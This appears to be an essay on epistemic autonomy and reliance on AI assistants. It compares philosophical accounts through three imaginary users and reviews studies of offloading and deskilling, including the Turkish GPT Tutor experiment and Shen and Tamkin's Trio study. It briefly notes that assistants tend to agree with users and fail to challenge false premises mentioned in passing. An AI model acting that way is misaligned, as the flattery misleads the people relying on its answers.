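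## What epistemic autonomy is and what is lost when others do the checking

Someone whose own checking barely improves on her AI assistant's accuracy may still have beliefs that are mostly true and, if reliabilists are right, justified. But many people would say she has stopped thinking for herself. Whether they are right depends on what epistemic autonomy is, which philosophers disagree about.

Three imaginary users, Nora, Ruth and Maya, help to compare the accounts. Each asks the same assistant whether she can take two medicines together, and it correctly answers that the medicines don't interact at normal doses. Nora believes it but couldn't say why. Ruth believes it because she has compared many of the assistant's answers about common medicines with her pharmacist's and found them correct. Maya has no such record, so she asks what the active ingredients are, how the body breaks them down,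 and how one could affect the other. She objects that both might cause drowsiness, and accepts the answer once she can see why it is right.

### Self-reliance and self-governance

One traditional account equates autonomy with self-reliance. Sato (2018), in *An Interpersonal-Epistemic Account of Intellectual Autonomy*, illustrates it with Descartes, who set aside what he had learned from books because they contained so many uncertain claims and errors. Matheson and Lougheed, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on epistemic autonomy, quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of a self-reliant person as someone who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker rejects this ideal because she thinks any being like us who tried to live by it would be paranoid, cognitively lacking or incoherent. Hardwig makes much the same point when he warns about crude and untested beliefs. Even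 Maya falls short of the ideal, because she takes the facts about the ingredients on the assistant's word. The account therefore puts her in the same class as Nora, which leaves out most of what people care about when they ask whether someone thinks for herself.

T. M. Scanlon proposed a milder standard in 1972. An autonomous person may rely on other people's judgement, but she must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it is probably correct, and to weigh it against contrary evidence. Ruth meets this standard, but Maya may not, because an explanation can be coherent and still start from false facts, and she has no particular reason to trust the facts she was given. Scanlon's standard is close to what reductionists require for justification. If he is right about autonomy and non-reductionists are right about justification, a person who believes a speaker by default can be justified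 without being autonomous.

Linda Zagzebski understands autonomy as self-governance. In her view, a person governs her beliefs by reflecting on them conscientiously, which means using her faculties as well as she can to reach the truth, and by resolving the conflicts she finds. If Ruth read a leaflet that contradicted the assistant, she would have to look for the cause of the conflict. Conscientious reflection can lead a person to defer, so autonomy in Zagzebski's sense is compatible with preemption.

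Her critics think this asks too little. Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, objects that people can do their best and still manage their thinking badly, just as trying to be honest doesn't always make someone honest. Tanesini, in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, points out that a feeling of conflict is a poor guide to real inconsistency, and that wishful thinking can remove the feeling. A user who badly wants to take her cough medicine may feel no conflict when the assistant says she can. Sato adds that people often overlook their own inconsistencies until someone questions them, and so counts questioning, often with others, as part of autonomy. Maya's conversation is questioning of this kind, although an assistant that tends to agree with its users is a weak questioner.

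### Being answerable for a belief

On Tanesini's own account, autonomy consists in answerability. A person is answerable for a belief if it reflects the quality of her judgement, so she must be able to weigh reasons for and against it and consider alternatives. She doesn't have to weigh them well. Someone who goes sailing without checking the weather forecast is answerable for a bad decision, because she could have considered staying ashore. A follower who can no longer consider that her guru might be wrong isn't answerable for believing him, even if she can recite reasons for doing so. Believing something just because someone said it can be autonomous, as long as the believer can consider reasons for distrusting the speaker.

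Whether Nora is autonomous on this account depends on why she can't explain her belief. If she hasn't thought about it but could seriously consider that the assistant might be wrong, she is answerable and may deserve criticism. If long habit has made that possibility unthinkable to her, she has lost her autonomy on this subject. The effect of payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiments suggests that many people who accept wrong answers can still question them.

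Tanesini accepts that an autonomous person can be careless, prejudiced or unreliable. She thinks autonomy matters because it qualifies a person to be an informant, someone who can give others her word and answer for it. A source of information doesn't need this ability. If a student arrives late and covered in sweat, his teacher can infer that he has been running, but he hasn't told her so. An assistant that can't answer for its outputs would be a source of information rather than an informant, however accurate it is.

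### Knowing when to think for oneself

Matheson treats autonomy as an intellectual virtue between two faults. The Maverick insists on working everything out himself, and so knows little. The Codependent defers on nearly every question, including whom to defer to. An autonomous person judges well when and how to rely on her own thinking and on other people's, and she acts on these judgements because she cares about the truth.

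This person controls how she inquires. Hardly anyone can stop believing something at will, but Nora could decide to open the leaflet, much as a person can decide to apply for a job but not whether she gets it. On a routine question about two common medicines, Ruth may exercise the virtue at least as well as Maya, since she has found out how far she can rely on the source. Nora also relied on a good source, but not through any judgement of her own. One belief can't settle whether any of them has the virtue, because a character trait shows over many questions.

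Matheson lists considerations that should guide these judgements. Deferring can give a person knowledge she couldn't get alone, but if she has expertise or wants to understand, she has reason to think the question through herself. He also argues that someone who tells us something has vouched for it, so refusing to take her word without good reason can wrong her, and is an injustice if it comes from prejudice. This reason for deferring doesn't carry over to assistants, because if an assistant can't vouch for anything, a user who checks its answers wrongs nobody.

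Matheson's account lacks a way to weigh these considerations against each other. Telling Nora to judge well when to rely on her assistant is sound advice, but she would need to know a lot about assistants and medicines to follow it.

### Equal standing and degrees of autonomy

A person can endorse the way she thinks and still seem to lack autonomy. Matheson borrows the philosopher Marina Oshana's example of Harriet, who is content to be subservient to her husband because the people around her have reinforced her belief that she is his inferior. *A relational account of intellectual autonomy* (2020) argues that a person is intellectually autonomous only if she has a sense of being an equal among the people who seek and share knowledge, a sense Harriet seems to lack. Someone who has it presumably feels entitled to ask for reasons and to object.

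The descriptions of Nora, Ruth and Maya don't show whether they have this sense. Nora may accept the answer because she is busy, or because she thinks it isn't her place to question a system that knows far more than she does. Tanesini describes how people whose opinions are regularly dismissed can lose trust in their own judgement and stop forming their own reasons. A patient whose doctors have often dismissed her might regain some confidence from an assistant that answers all her questions, or she might conclude that her judgement is worth even less than she thought. The relational account explains why such histories matter, but it also makes a person's autonomy depend partly on how other people have treated her.

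Rather than a single requirement, *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (Bracker and van Woudenberg, 2026) proposes four typical features of autonomy, each a matter of degree: figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously. In the paper's example, nine-year-old Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses the writing assistant Grammarly, but a professional editor using it keeps a high degree of autonomy. This seems right, because a child often can't tell good suggestions from bad ones the way an editor can.

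The graded account describes the difference between Ruth and Maya better than a plain yes or no would. Ruth has good reasons for her trust but has figured out little herself, while the reverse is true of Maya. But the account needs a way to decide how far one feature can make up for the lack of another. Bracker and van Woudenberg also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence while becoming dependent on a system. Maya is in more danger of this than Nora, who doesn't think she has worked anything out. Maya could test herself by trying to explain the answer to a friend without the assistant.

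### Levy's case for interdependence

Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that "intellectual autonomy" is the wrong name for a real virtue. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down", which they define as refusing to listen to the right people at the right time and in the right way, so it often calls for respectful listening. They judge clear cases as we do, but Levy thinks the name would make them too tolerant of people who interrupt and heckle.

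He thinks the word "autonomy" does similar harm. Philosophers who use it first have to explain that they don't mean independence, and Matheson has to explain why it sounds odd to tell the Maverick to be more autonomous. Conspiracy theorists urge people to do their own research, and Levy observes that the usual response is to mock them for not having done any, which leaves the ideal of doing one's own research unchallenged. This anecdote about social media doesn't show that philosophers' choice of words has contributed to the problem.

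Levy would replace autonomy with "intellectual interdependence", the disposition to think with others and consult them. He takes the term from Heather Battaly, who regards interdependence and autonomy as separate virtues. Her example of too much autonomy is someone who forms a firm belief about whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe, although nobody is reliable on this question. Levy replies that this person could find out that nobody is reliable only by consulting experts in several sciences, and that the mistake was failing to do so. On his account, thinking with others is always active and involves looking for signs of competence and consensus, considering whether a claim is plausible, and contributing what one knows.

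Ruth does well by this standard and Nora badly. But "interdependence" can mislead too when the source is an AI assistant. Colleagues depend on each other, but Ruth's assistant doesn't depend on her in the way she depends on it. Levy himself has gone back to the word "autonomy". In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026), Carter and Levy argue that epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. Catherine Elgin also keeps the word. According to New Books Network, she argues in *Epistemic Ecology* (2025) that autonomy and interdependence strengthen each other, because people learn to correct themselves by shared standards and then help to maintain those standards.

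The table shows whether each of the three users is autonomous in believing the answer under each account. For Levy's account, it shows instead whether the user is interdependent.

| Account | Nora, who can't say why | Ruth, who has checked the source | Maya, who works it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | No | No | No, because the assistant supplied the facts |
| Scanlon's standard | No | Yes | Only if she has reasons to trust those facts |
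| Zagzebski's self-governance | No, unless reflection plays some part in her trust | Yes | Yes |
| Tanesini's answerability | Yes, if she could consider that the assistant is wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Matheson's virtue | No | Yes, if she judges as well on other questions | Yes, if she also judges well which facts to check |
| Equal standing | Depends on how she sees herself | Depends on how she sees herself | Depends on how she sees herself |
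| Bracker and van Woudenberg's degrees | Low | High for well-founded trust, low for figuring things out | High for figuring things out, lower for well-founded trust |
| Levy's interdependence | No | Yes | Yes, more so if she consults other sources |

Every account except strict self-reliance lets a person rely on an assistant and remain autonomous, but each has a drawback. On Zagzebski's account, an autonomous person can be badly wrong about whom to trust. On the answerability account, autonomy is so easy to have that it is hardly an achievement. Matheson avoids both problems by requiring judgements that really are good, but then a user may be unable to tell whether she is autonomous, just as she may be unable to tell whether she is justified if reliabilism is true. He partly addresses this by allowing that what counts as a good judgement can depend on her evidence.

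### What is missing when every answer is true

Even if reliance and autonomy are compatible, a person may wonder why she should ever work something out when she could ask. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, presents this as a conflict between autonomy and the love of truth. For nearly any question, someone else is better placed to find the answer. A hockey fan who hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky would still hold the points record even if Gretzky had never scored a goal could add up the figures from every game, but he would waste his time and probably make a mistake. An amateur baker who wants a perfect dessert should let Martha Stewart make it. AI assistants make the puzzle more pressing because they offer quick answers on almost any subject, and on many subjects they are more reliable than the person asking.

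If an assistant never gave a false answer, and its users had excellent reason to believe this, the beliefs they formed from its answers would be true and justified, so anything they still lacked on those questions would have to be something else.

People who take someone's word for a claim may not understand why it is true. Matheson describes Dana, a logic student whose professor tells her that one of De Morgan's laws is valid. Under this law, denying that two statements are both true is equivalent to saying that at least one of them is false. Dana believes her professor and knows that the law is valid, but she doesn't see why until she thinks it over one night. Duncan Pritchard makes a similar point about a child whose father tells him that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child can know this without having any idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

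Some medicines interact because one slows the body's breakdown of the other, which then builds up in the blood. A person who understands this can see why a dose that is safe alone might be dangerous in combination, and can spot a possible problem with a new prescription before asking about it. Nora and Ruth have learned only that one pair of medicines is safe.

Zagzebski holds that nobody can give another person understanding, and that a good teacher can only create the conditions for it. Kenneth Boyd disagrees, arguing that testimony can convey understanding when the connections are easy to grasp. For example, most adults who hear that the lift has stopped because the power is off immediately understand why. Whoever is right, a user can ask an assistant to explain its answer, so relying on it doesn't prevent her from understanding. Matheson's argument counts only against what he calls "mere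 deference", accepting an answer without also considering the reasons for it. Dana could believe her professor first and work out the proof later.

Some philosophers think Nora may even lack knowledge. Levy reports that Jesús Vega-Encabo discusses the view that a person knows something only if her belief is true because she used her abilities well. On this view, Nora deserves no credit for being right if the assistant did all the work. Levy replies that intelligent deference can earn credit too, which would cover Ruth. Vega-Encabo himself locates autonomy especially in deciding when to explore a question oneself and when to defer. Tweedt's *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of J. Adam Carter's book, describes a related condition, that knowledge must come about through the knower and not because an external device compelled it. An assistant doesn't compel belief, so Nora could meet this condition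 more easily than the credit requirement.

Trying to understand something can be worthwhile even if the attempt fails. In Matheson's example, Carl reads several books on climate change but can't follow the statistics, so he continues to rely on the scientific consensus. He has still learned what kinds of evidence the scientists use, and that he isn't good at assessing it. A perfect assistant could teach him about the evidence and tell him that he isn't good at assessing it, but people often learn their limits best by trying something and failing.

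### Noticing error

Even if an assistant never gave a false answer, its users would still have to decide whether to change their minds when they heard something from another source. Matheson imagines Bill, who believes on a reliable person's word that butter is healthier than margarine. Bill then hears that some nutrition studies were seriously flawed. Because he doesn't know whether his informant relied on them, he can't tell whether the news undermines his belief. He would have a similar problem with a new study in favour of butter, since his informant may already have taken it into account.

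Nora would be in Bill's position if she read that researchers had withdrawn some studies of cough medicines. If she asked a perfect assistant whether this makes a difference, she could rely on the answer, but a real one might have made the mistake she was asking it to find. Being able to notice errors herself would help protect her, since even a long record of true answers can't guarantee that the next one will be true.

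### Giving reasons to other people

Suppose a neighbour asks the three women whether she can take the same two medicines. Nora can only repeat what the assistant said. Ruth can explain why she trusts it on common medicines, and Maya can explain why the medicines don't affect each other. Only Maya's explanation could prompt the neighbour to mention that she has liver disease, which may change how her body breaks the medicines down. The assistant's answer was true for Nora, but the reasons behind it would help other people see whether it is true for them.

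Tanesini's idea of an informant suggests a further loss. People consult Ruth and Maya partly because the two women can answer for what they say. If everyone knows that Nora only repeats her assistant's answers, they may as well ask the assistant themselves. They would do her no injustice, but she would no longer have a part in informing them. Tanesini thinks people need others to recognise them as informants to get most of the epistemic value of autonomy.

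### Which questions get asked

Matheson distinguishes autonomy in answering questions from autonomy in choosing them. C. A. J. Coady includes the second in what he calls self-creation, the freedom to shape one's intellectual life by deciding what matters in it. An assistant that answers every question truthfully could leave this freedom intact, because its users still choose what to ask. But when Nora asks whether two medicines interact, she assumes that she needs both. Many coughs get better without any medicine, and a true answer to her question would not correct her assumption.

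Matheson and Lougheed give the example of a juror, Sally, who sees only some of the evidence because a judge has excluded material that might prejudice her. This may make her more likely to reach the right verdict, but she hasn't chosen what to consider. Philosophers call such interference epistemic paternalism. The rules of evidence are public, and lawyers can argue about them. But a company that chose which follow-up questions its assistant suggests could influence what users think about without telling them anything false, and users might never learn how it chose.

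In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) applies a similar worry to people who want to revise a belief. He adapts an example about Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and believes that white people like her are superior, but later learns there is no scientific evidence for this. Coeckelbergh describes three ways AI could make it harder for her to give up the belief. Propagandists can use it to target her, and the algorithms behind search engines and social media can keep her among people who agree with her. AI can also make statistical correlations so readily available that she stops looking for causes.

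This last influence could operate even if every answer were true. Claire might learn about a real correlation between skin colour and success in her society and take it as support for her belief. She remains free to ask what causes the correlation, but only changing her belief requires work. Coeckelbergh compares this to a nudge, as when a supermarket displays some products prominently without stopping anyone from buying others.

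Coeckelbergh offers no measurements of these effects, and his examples come mainly from social media and search engines. An assistant could also make it easier for Claire to change her mind, since she could ask it what explains the correlation and learn about discrimination and inherited wealth. But she would have to think to ask. The assistant might not raise the subject itself, since models in tests objected less often to false statements that users mentioned only in passing.

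### The value of independent inquiry

Thinking for oneself can benefit other people. Finnur Dellsén argues that a community gains when its experts think independently, because their agreement is then better evidence. If several doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, she has more reason to believe it than if they had conferred first.

The Condorcet jury theorem shows how large this benefit can be. Suppose 101 doctors consider a hard yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they all adopt the verdict of an assistant that is right 95% of the time. A patient who consults one doctor is much better off, because her doctor's accuracy has risen from 60% to 95%. But the majority is now right only 95% of the time, and the doctors' agreement is no evidence that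 the assistant is right, because they would agree even if it were wrong.

Real doctors learn from many of the same textbooks, so their errors overlap and the majority's advantage would be smaller. The argument also applies mainly to experts. If each member of a group is right less than half the time, enlarging the group makes its majority more likely to be wrong. Matheson therefore doubts that society learns much when someone without scientific training looks into whether people are changing the climate. He thinks society can benefit indirectly if the effort makes that person more careful or humble.

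Allan Hazlett argues that preferring to see things for yourself need not be selfish, because beliefs formed without deference sometimes have social value. Levy concedes that independence may have a benefit that interdependence lacks, since groups can reason better when some members are stubborn. But he thinks institutions such as peer review can secure most of this benefit by giving dissent a useful form. Peer review would do this less well if all the reviewers asked the same assistant what was wrong with a paper.

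### The case for cognitive outsourcing

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij denies that cognitive outsourcing, or leaving the collection and processing of information to others, is epistemically wrong in itself. Relying on a bad source is a mistake because the source is bad, and relying on a good one may be the best way to find the truth. Matheson and Lougheed point out that prominent defences of epistemic paternalism, including his, assume that truth is the main goal of inquiry. If it is, much of what outsourcing takes away matters only because sources make mistakes. If people knew that an assistant was never wrong, they would have much less need to notice errors or compare independent opinions.

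Understanding is harder to account for in this way. Dana believed everything her professor had told her about De Morgan's law, including that the two forms are equivalent, and still didn't see why it was valid. Her case counts against the reply that understanding consists of further true beliefs, such as beliefs about how the body breaks down two medicines, which an assistant can also supply. Even a perfect source of answers also wouldn't settle which truths are worth a person's time. These are good reasons to try to understand some things and to keep choosing one's own questions, but not to work out everything one could ask about.

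Ahlstrom-Vij's claim is also easier to accept for outsourcing in general than for a particular assistant. Someone who outsources well has to find a reliable source. She can ask others for help, but if she leaves the whole task to them and uses no judgement of her own, she becomes Matheson's Codependent. Brown makes a similar distinction about patients in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*. She suggests that depending on experts isn't in itself a problem for autonomy, then examines how doctors' expertise is likely to fall short.

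### Moral questions

Philosophers disagree most about deference on moral questions. Suppose Ruth's father has dementia and refuses his tablets, and she asks the assistant whether she may hide them in his food. People who are happy for her to take its word about drug interactions may still think she should work this out for herself. *Epistemic Autonomy*, the University of Oxford page for a research project led by Levy, draws a similar contrast. It seems acceptable to believe that vaccines are safe because an expert says so, but much less acceptable to believe on an expert's word that the community's welfare matters more than the individual's.

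Alison Hills's account of moral understanding suggests one reason for the difference. To understand why something is wrong, a person must grasp how the reasons make it wrong, not just know that it is wrong or what the reasons are. If Ruth only accepted the assistant's verdict, she might not see whether it would change if her father had agreed to the treatment before he became ill.

It is also hard to tell who is good at answering moral questions. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for subjects in which only an expert can recognise another expert. If ethics is one of them, Ruth's experience with the assistant is little help. She could check its answers about medicines against a pharmacist's, but she has no similar way to check its moral judgements.

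These arguments don't rule out all moral deference. Someone who has never cared for a person with dementia may have good reason to give weight to the view of a nurse who has done so for years. Refusing to take another person's word can be a moral failure. In Matheson's example, a credible colleague tells a man that someone at work has harassed her, but he gives his own impressions of the accused as much weight as her word.

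Moral decisions also depend on facts, and deferring to others about those facts is much less controversial. Ruth can ask the assistant whether crushing the tablets would change how quickly her father's body absorbs the drug, and check its answer with the pharmacist. She would still have to decide whether the benefit to him justifies deceiving him.

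## What handing thinking to AI does to memory and skill

Ruth can decide for herself whether to deceive her father only if she can still think such questions through, and Maya needs a similar ability to follow an explanation of why two medicines don't interact. Philosophers who write about epistemic autonomy mostly take this ability for granted. They ask when a person may rely on someone else, but not whether doing so changes what she can do alone. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to test whether relying on AI assistants has this effect.

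People who discuss these tests often confuse four outcomes. Suppose a pupil does his algebra homework with an assistant. We can measure how well he does with the assistant open, and how well he does in an exam without it. If he does badly in the exam, he may never have learned the method, or he may have known it last year and forgotten it since. Only forgetting it would be deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from one exam. They would have to know what he could do before he started using the assistant, and test him again months later to see whether any change lasted.

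### What people gain and give up

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define the term as using physical action to change a task so that it demands less mental work. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Typing a question to an assistant also fits the definition, though an assistant can take over reasoning as well as remembering.

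Handing over memory tasks has immediate benefits. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes an experiment in which people who could save a list of words on a computer learned the next list more easily, because the first one interfered less. In another, external reminders helped people carry out their plans. But a person who saves a list gives up a chance to memorise it, and has little to fall back on if she loses the file. She may give up more when she hands over a task that builds a skill, because working through one problem helps with later ones. The woman who asked about her two medicines gave up very little, since she would not have worked out the answer anyway, but a pharmacy student who asked an assistant every such question could miss much of her training.

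*From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* explains Risko and Gilbert's proposal that people decide whether to offload by consulting their beliefs about their own abilities and about the aid. These beliefs often serve people well. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) asked people to learn word pairs and let them save some on a computer. Participants tended to save the most difficult pairs, as someone with a good sense of their own memory would.

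But confidence can also affect the choice to offload when it is unrelated to ability. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of research on reminders, describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted the difficulty of a visual task until everyone was about equally accurate. Differences in confidence on that task still predicted how much people used reminders in a separate memory task. *Get the unbalance right* adds that people tend to offload more than they need to, and offload more if an earlier task allowed it.

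Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, measured how much people lose through such mistakes by offering them a larger reward for using their own memory than for using reminders. Suppose a person earns 10 points for each item she remembers unaided and 7 points for each item if she uses a reminder that never fails. If she remembers 80% of items, she earns an average of 8 points per item from memory, so she should do without the reminder. If she thinks she remembers only 60%, she will choose the reminder and lose an average of one point per item. This calculation leaves out any benefit to her memory from practice, so it may understate her loss.

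### Search engines and calculators

Socrates feared that writing would "implant forgetfulness" in people's souls (quoted in *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload*). The best-known modern version of this worry concerns search engines. In 2011, the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up later. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that parts of that study have repeatedly failed to replicate. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) still calls the effect well documented, but it is hard to see why. The failed replications don't prove that search engines leave memory untouched, but they make the 2011 experiments poor evidence of harm from AI assistants.

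Looking things up may become a habit. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes an experiment in which people answered hard trivia questions either with Google or from memory, then easier ones using either method. Of those who had started with Google, 30% did not try to answer any of the easy questions from memory. Matthew Fisher and colleagues found in 2015 that searching online inflates people's estimates of their own knowledge. This can discourage learning, since a person who thinks she already understands something has little reason to study it.

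The record on calculators is more reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54. Both found that pupils who used calculators got better at mathematical operations and problem solving. *The calculator analogy* attributes much of the effect of calculators to teaching and context. A calculator also leaves most of a word problem to the pupil, who has to decide which numbers to combine and how, whereas an AI assistant can take the problem as printed and return a finished solution. Margondai and colleagues say this difference might make generative AI more harmful than earlier tools, but that this is still only a hypothesis.

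In a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weak evidence that technology protects the mind, because people whose minds are failing may stop using it. But the result counts against the idea that everyday technology has caused widespread mental decline.

### Performance with AI

People usually do better while they have AI help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured this improvement at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

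The researchers varied only what students could use during practice. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra hidden instructions. These included the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

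Pupils without AI earned about 28% of the available marks for practice. Those with GPT Base earned about 42% (48% more than pupils without AI), and those with GPT Tutor earned about 65% (127% more).

A high score with AI is no evidence that the user can check its answers. Pupils' scores on the problems GPT Base got wrong are more informative. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. They estimated that pupils who had it scored 36 percentage points higher than pupils without AI on problems it never got wrong, but about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Many pupils must have accepted wrong answers, as people did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so the benefit of having one during practice is probably larger now, and pupils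 would have fewer mistakes to catch.

### Performance once the AI is gone

In the exam, however, pupils who had practised without AI earned about 32% of the marks. Those who had practised with GPT Base earned 5.4 percentage points less, or 17% less in relative terms. Those who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so they showed no measurable benefit in the exam despite their much better practice scores.

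The pupils misjudged these effects. The GPT Base group did not think they had learned less than they would have without it, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done better in the exam because of it. Risko and Gilbert propose that people decide when to offload by judging their own ability. If so, these pupils would have had no reason to use GPT Base less.

GPT Base could have harmed learning by teaching pupils wrong methods or by letting them skip the work. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation. Exam scores did not suffer measurably more on problems resembling those where GPT Base tended to reason badly, and the message pupils sent it most often was "What is the answer?" The results for GPT Tutor don't settle the matter because, unlike GPT Base, it both withheld answers and had the correct solutions to work from.

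The exam results show that practising with GPT Base helped pupils less than practising with a textbook. Because pupils took each exam in the same session as the practice, the results don't show how much either group remembered a month later.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop after even briefer use, and also looked at whether people gave up. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments. In each, half or slightly more of the participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 while they worked on a series of problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The table shows how they did on those three.

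| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI throughout | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, a standard weak participants could easily meet with an AI supplying the answers. They kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the other group, which probably lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they selected people by a short test before anyone had AI help, and the difference in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

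Giving up explains only part of the drop. In the first experiment, the AI group solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, while the other group solved about 83%. If the AI group had skipped as few problems as the other group and solved the extra ones at the same 71% rate, they would have closed only about 6 points of the 17-point gap.

The skipping is also hard to interpret. Pay did not depend on getting answers right, and there was no penalty for skipping. After ten minutes of instant answers, people may have skipped the last three problems because they found them tedious or were annoyed at losing the help, rather than because they had become less persistent. We don't know whether they would have given up on something that mattered to them.

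People's later performance seemed to depend on how they had used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who said they had not used it solved 89%. But people chose how to use the AI, so these gaps may reflect differences between the people more than effects of the AI. The non-users' result suggests that this is at least partly true, because they had practised unaided like the group without AI, yet that group solved only 77%.

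Liu and colleagues connect their results with deskilling, but a simpler explanation is that the AI group missed some practice, since the comparison group had just solved up to a dozen fraction problems themselves. People who had used the AI for answers also scored 11 percentage points lower at the end than on the test beforehand, but less effort is a more plausible cause than forgetting, because adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. The researchers say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or grow with daily use.

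The experiments in Turkey and online give only indirect evidence about how well people check AI answers. Someone who can solve a fraction problem can use that skill to check an assistant's solution, so a person who solves fewer problems alone is probably worse at checking. But checking can be easier than solving, and the researchers did not give people a flawed AI answer at the end to see whether they would notice.

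### Abilities never acquired

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied learning from scratch in 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. In early trials, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI had used it anyway, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

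The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group completed the second task, whereas four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

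This is the clearest evidence here that AI help can prevent people from acquiring an ability. None of the participants had used Trio before, so the difference can't come from forgetting it. The evidence is also the most relevant to checking, because the groups differed most on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how such errors arise. Anthropic points out in its summary that people who supervise AI-written code need this debugging skill. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial motive to exaggerate this result.

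Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
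| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Some people therefore got AI help and still learned a good deal about Trio. The 86% average comes from only two people, and better programmers may have asked better questions, so we can't conclude from the table that copying their methods would work. But the results count against a simple rule that more help means less learning. Two groups had the assistant write their code, and the one that then asked about it did far better on the quiz than the one that pasted it in. Those who had the assistant fix their errors scored poorly even though they sent it many messages and took the longest, which suggests that being busy with an assistant doesn't necessarily mean working on the problem.

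The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it shows what programmers learned in about half an hour. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, 2018 to 2025, but is not an experiment. It looks for signs of AI use in the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that does not enforce any limit on AI use. Some users had links to teams for two elite contests, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. Among users without such links, those with stronger signs of AI use tended to gain skill more slowly. Users with such links did not show this pattern. Among some newer users who reached the ICPC, a larger shift towards these signs in practice went with better performance without AI.

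A possible explanation is that contests without AI select people who used it to add to their practice rather than replace it. If so, looking only at the winners would make AI seem harmless or even helpful, because the people it held back would not be among them. But users who were improving slowly for other reasons may also have turned to AI, so the records can't show how much of the slower growth AI caused.

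People may also learn less about a subject when an assistant summarises it. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either an AI system's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it. Those who used AI wrote less informative advice. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from also found the AI users' advice less helpful and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

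Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that the difference remained when both groups had the same facts available, so omissions by the AI system can't account for all of it. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who read several pages have to select and combine the information themselves.

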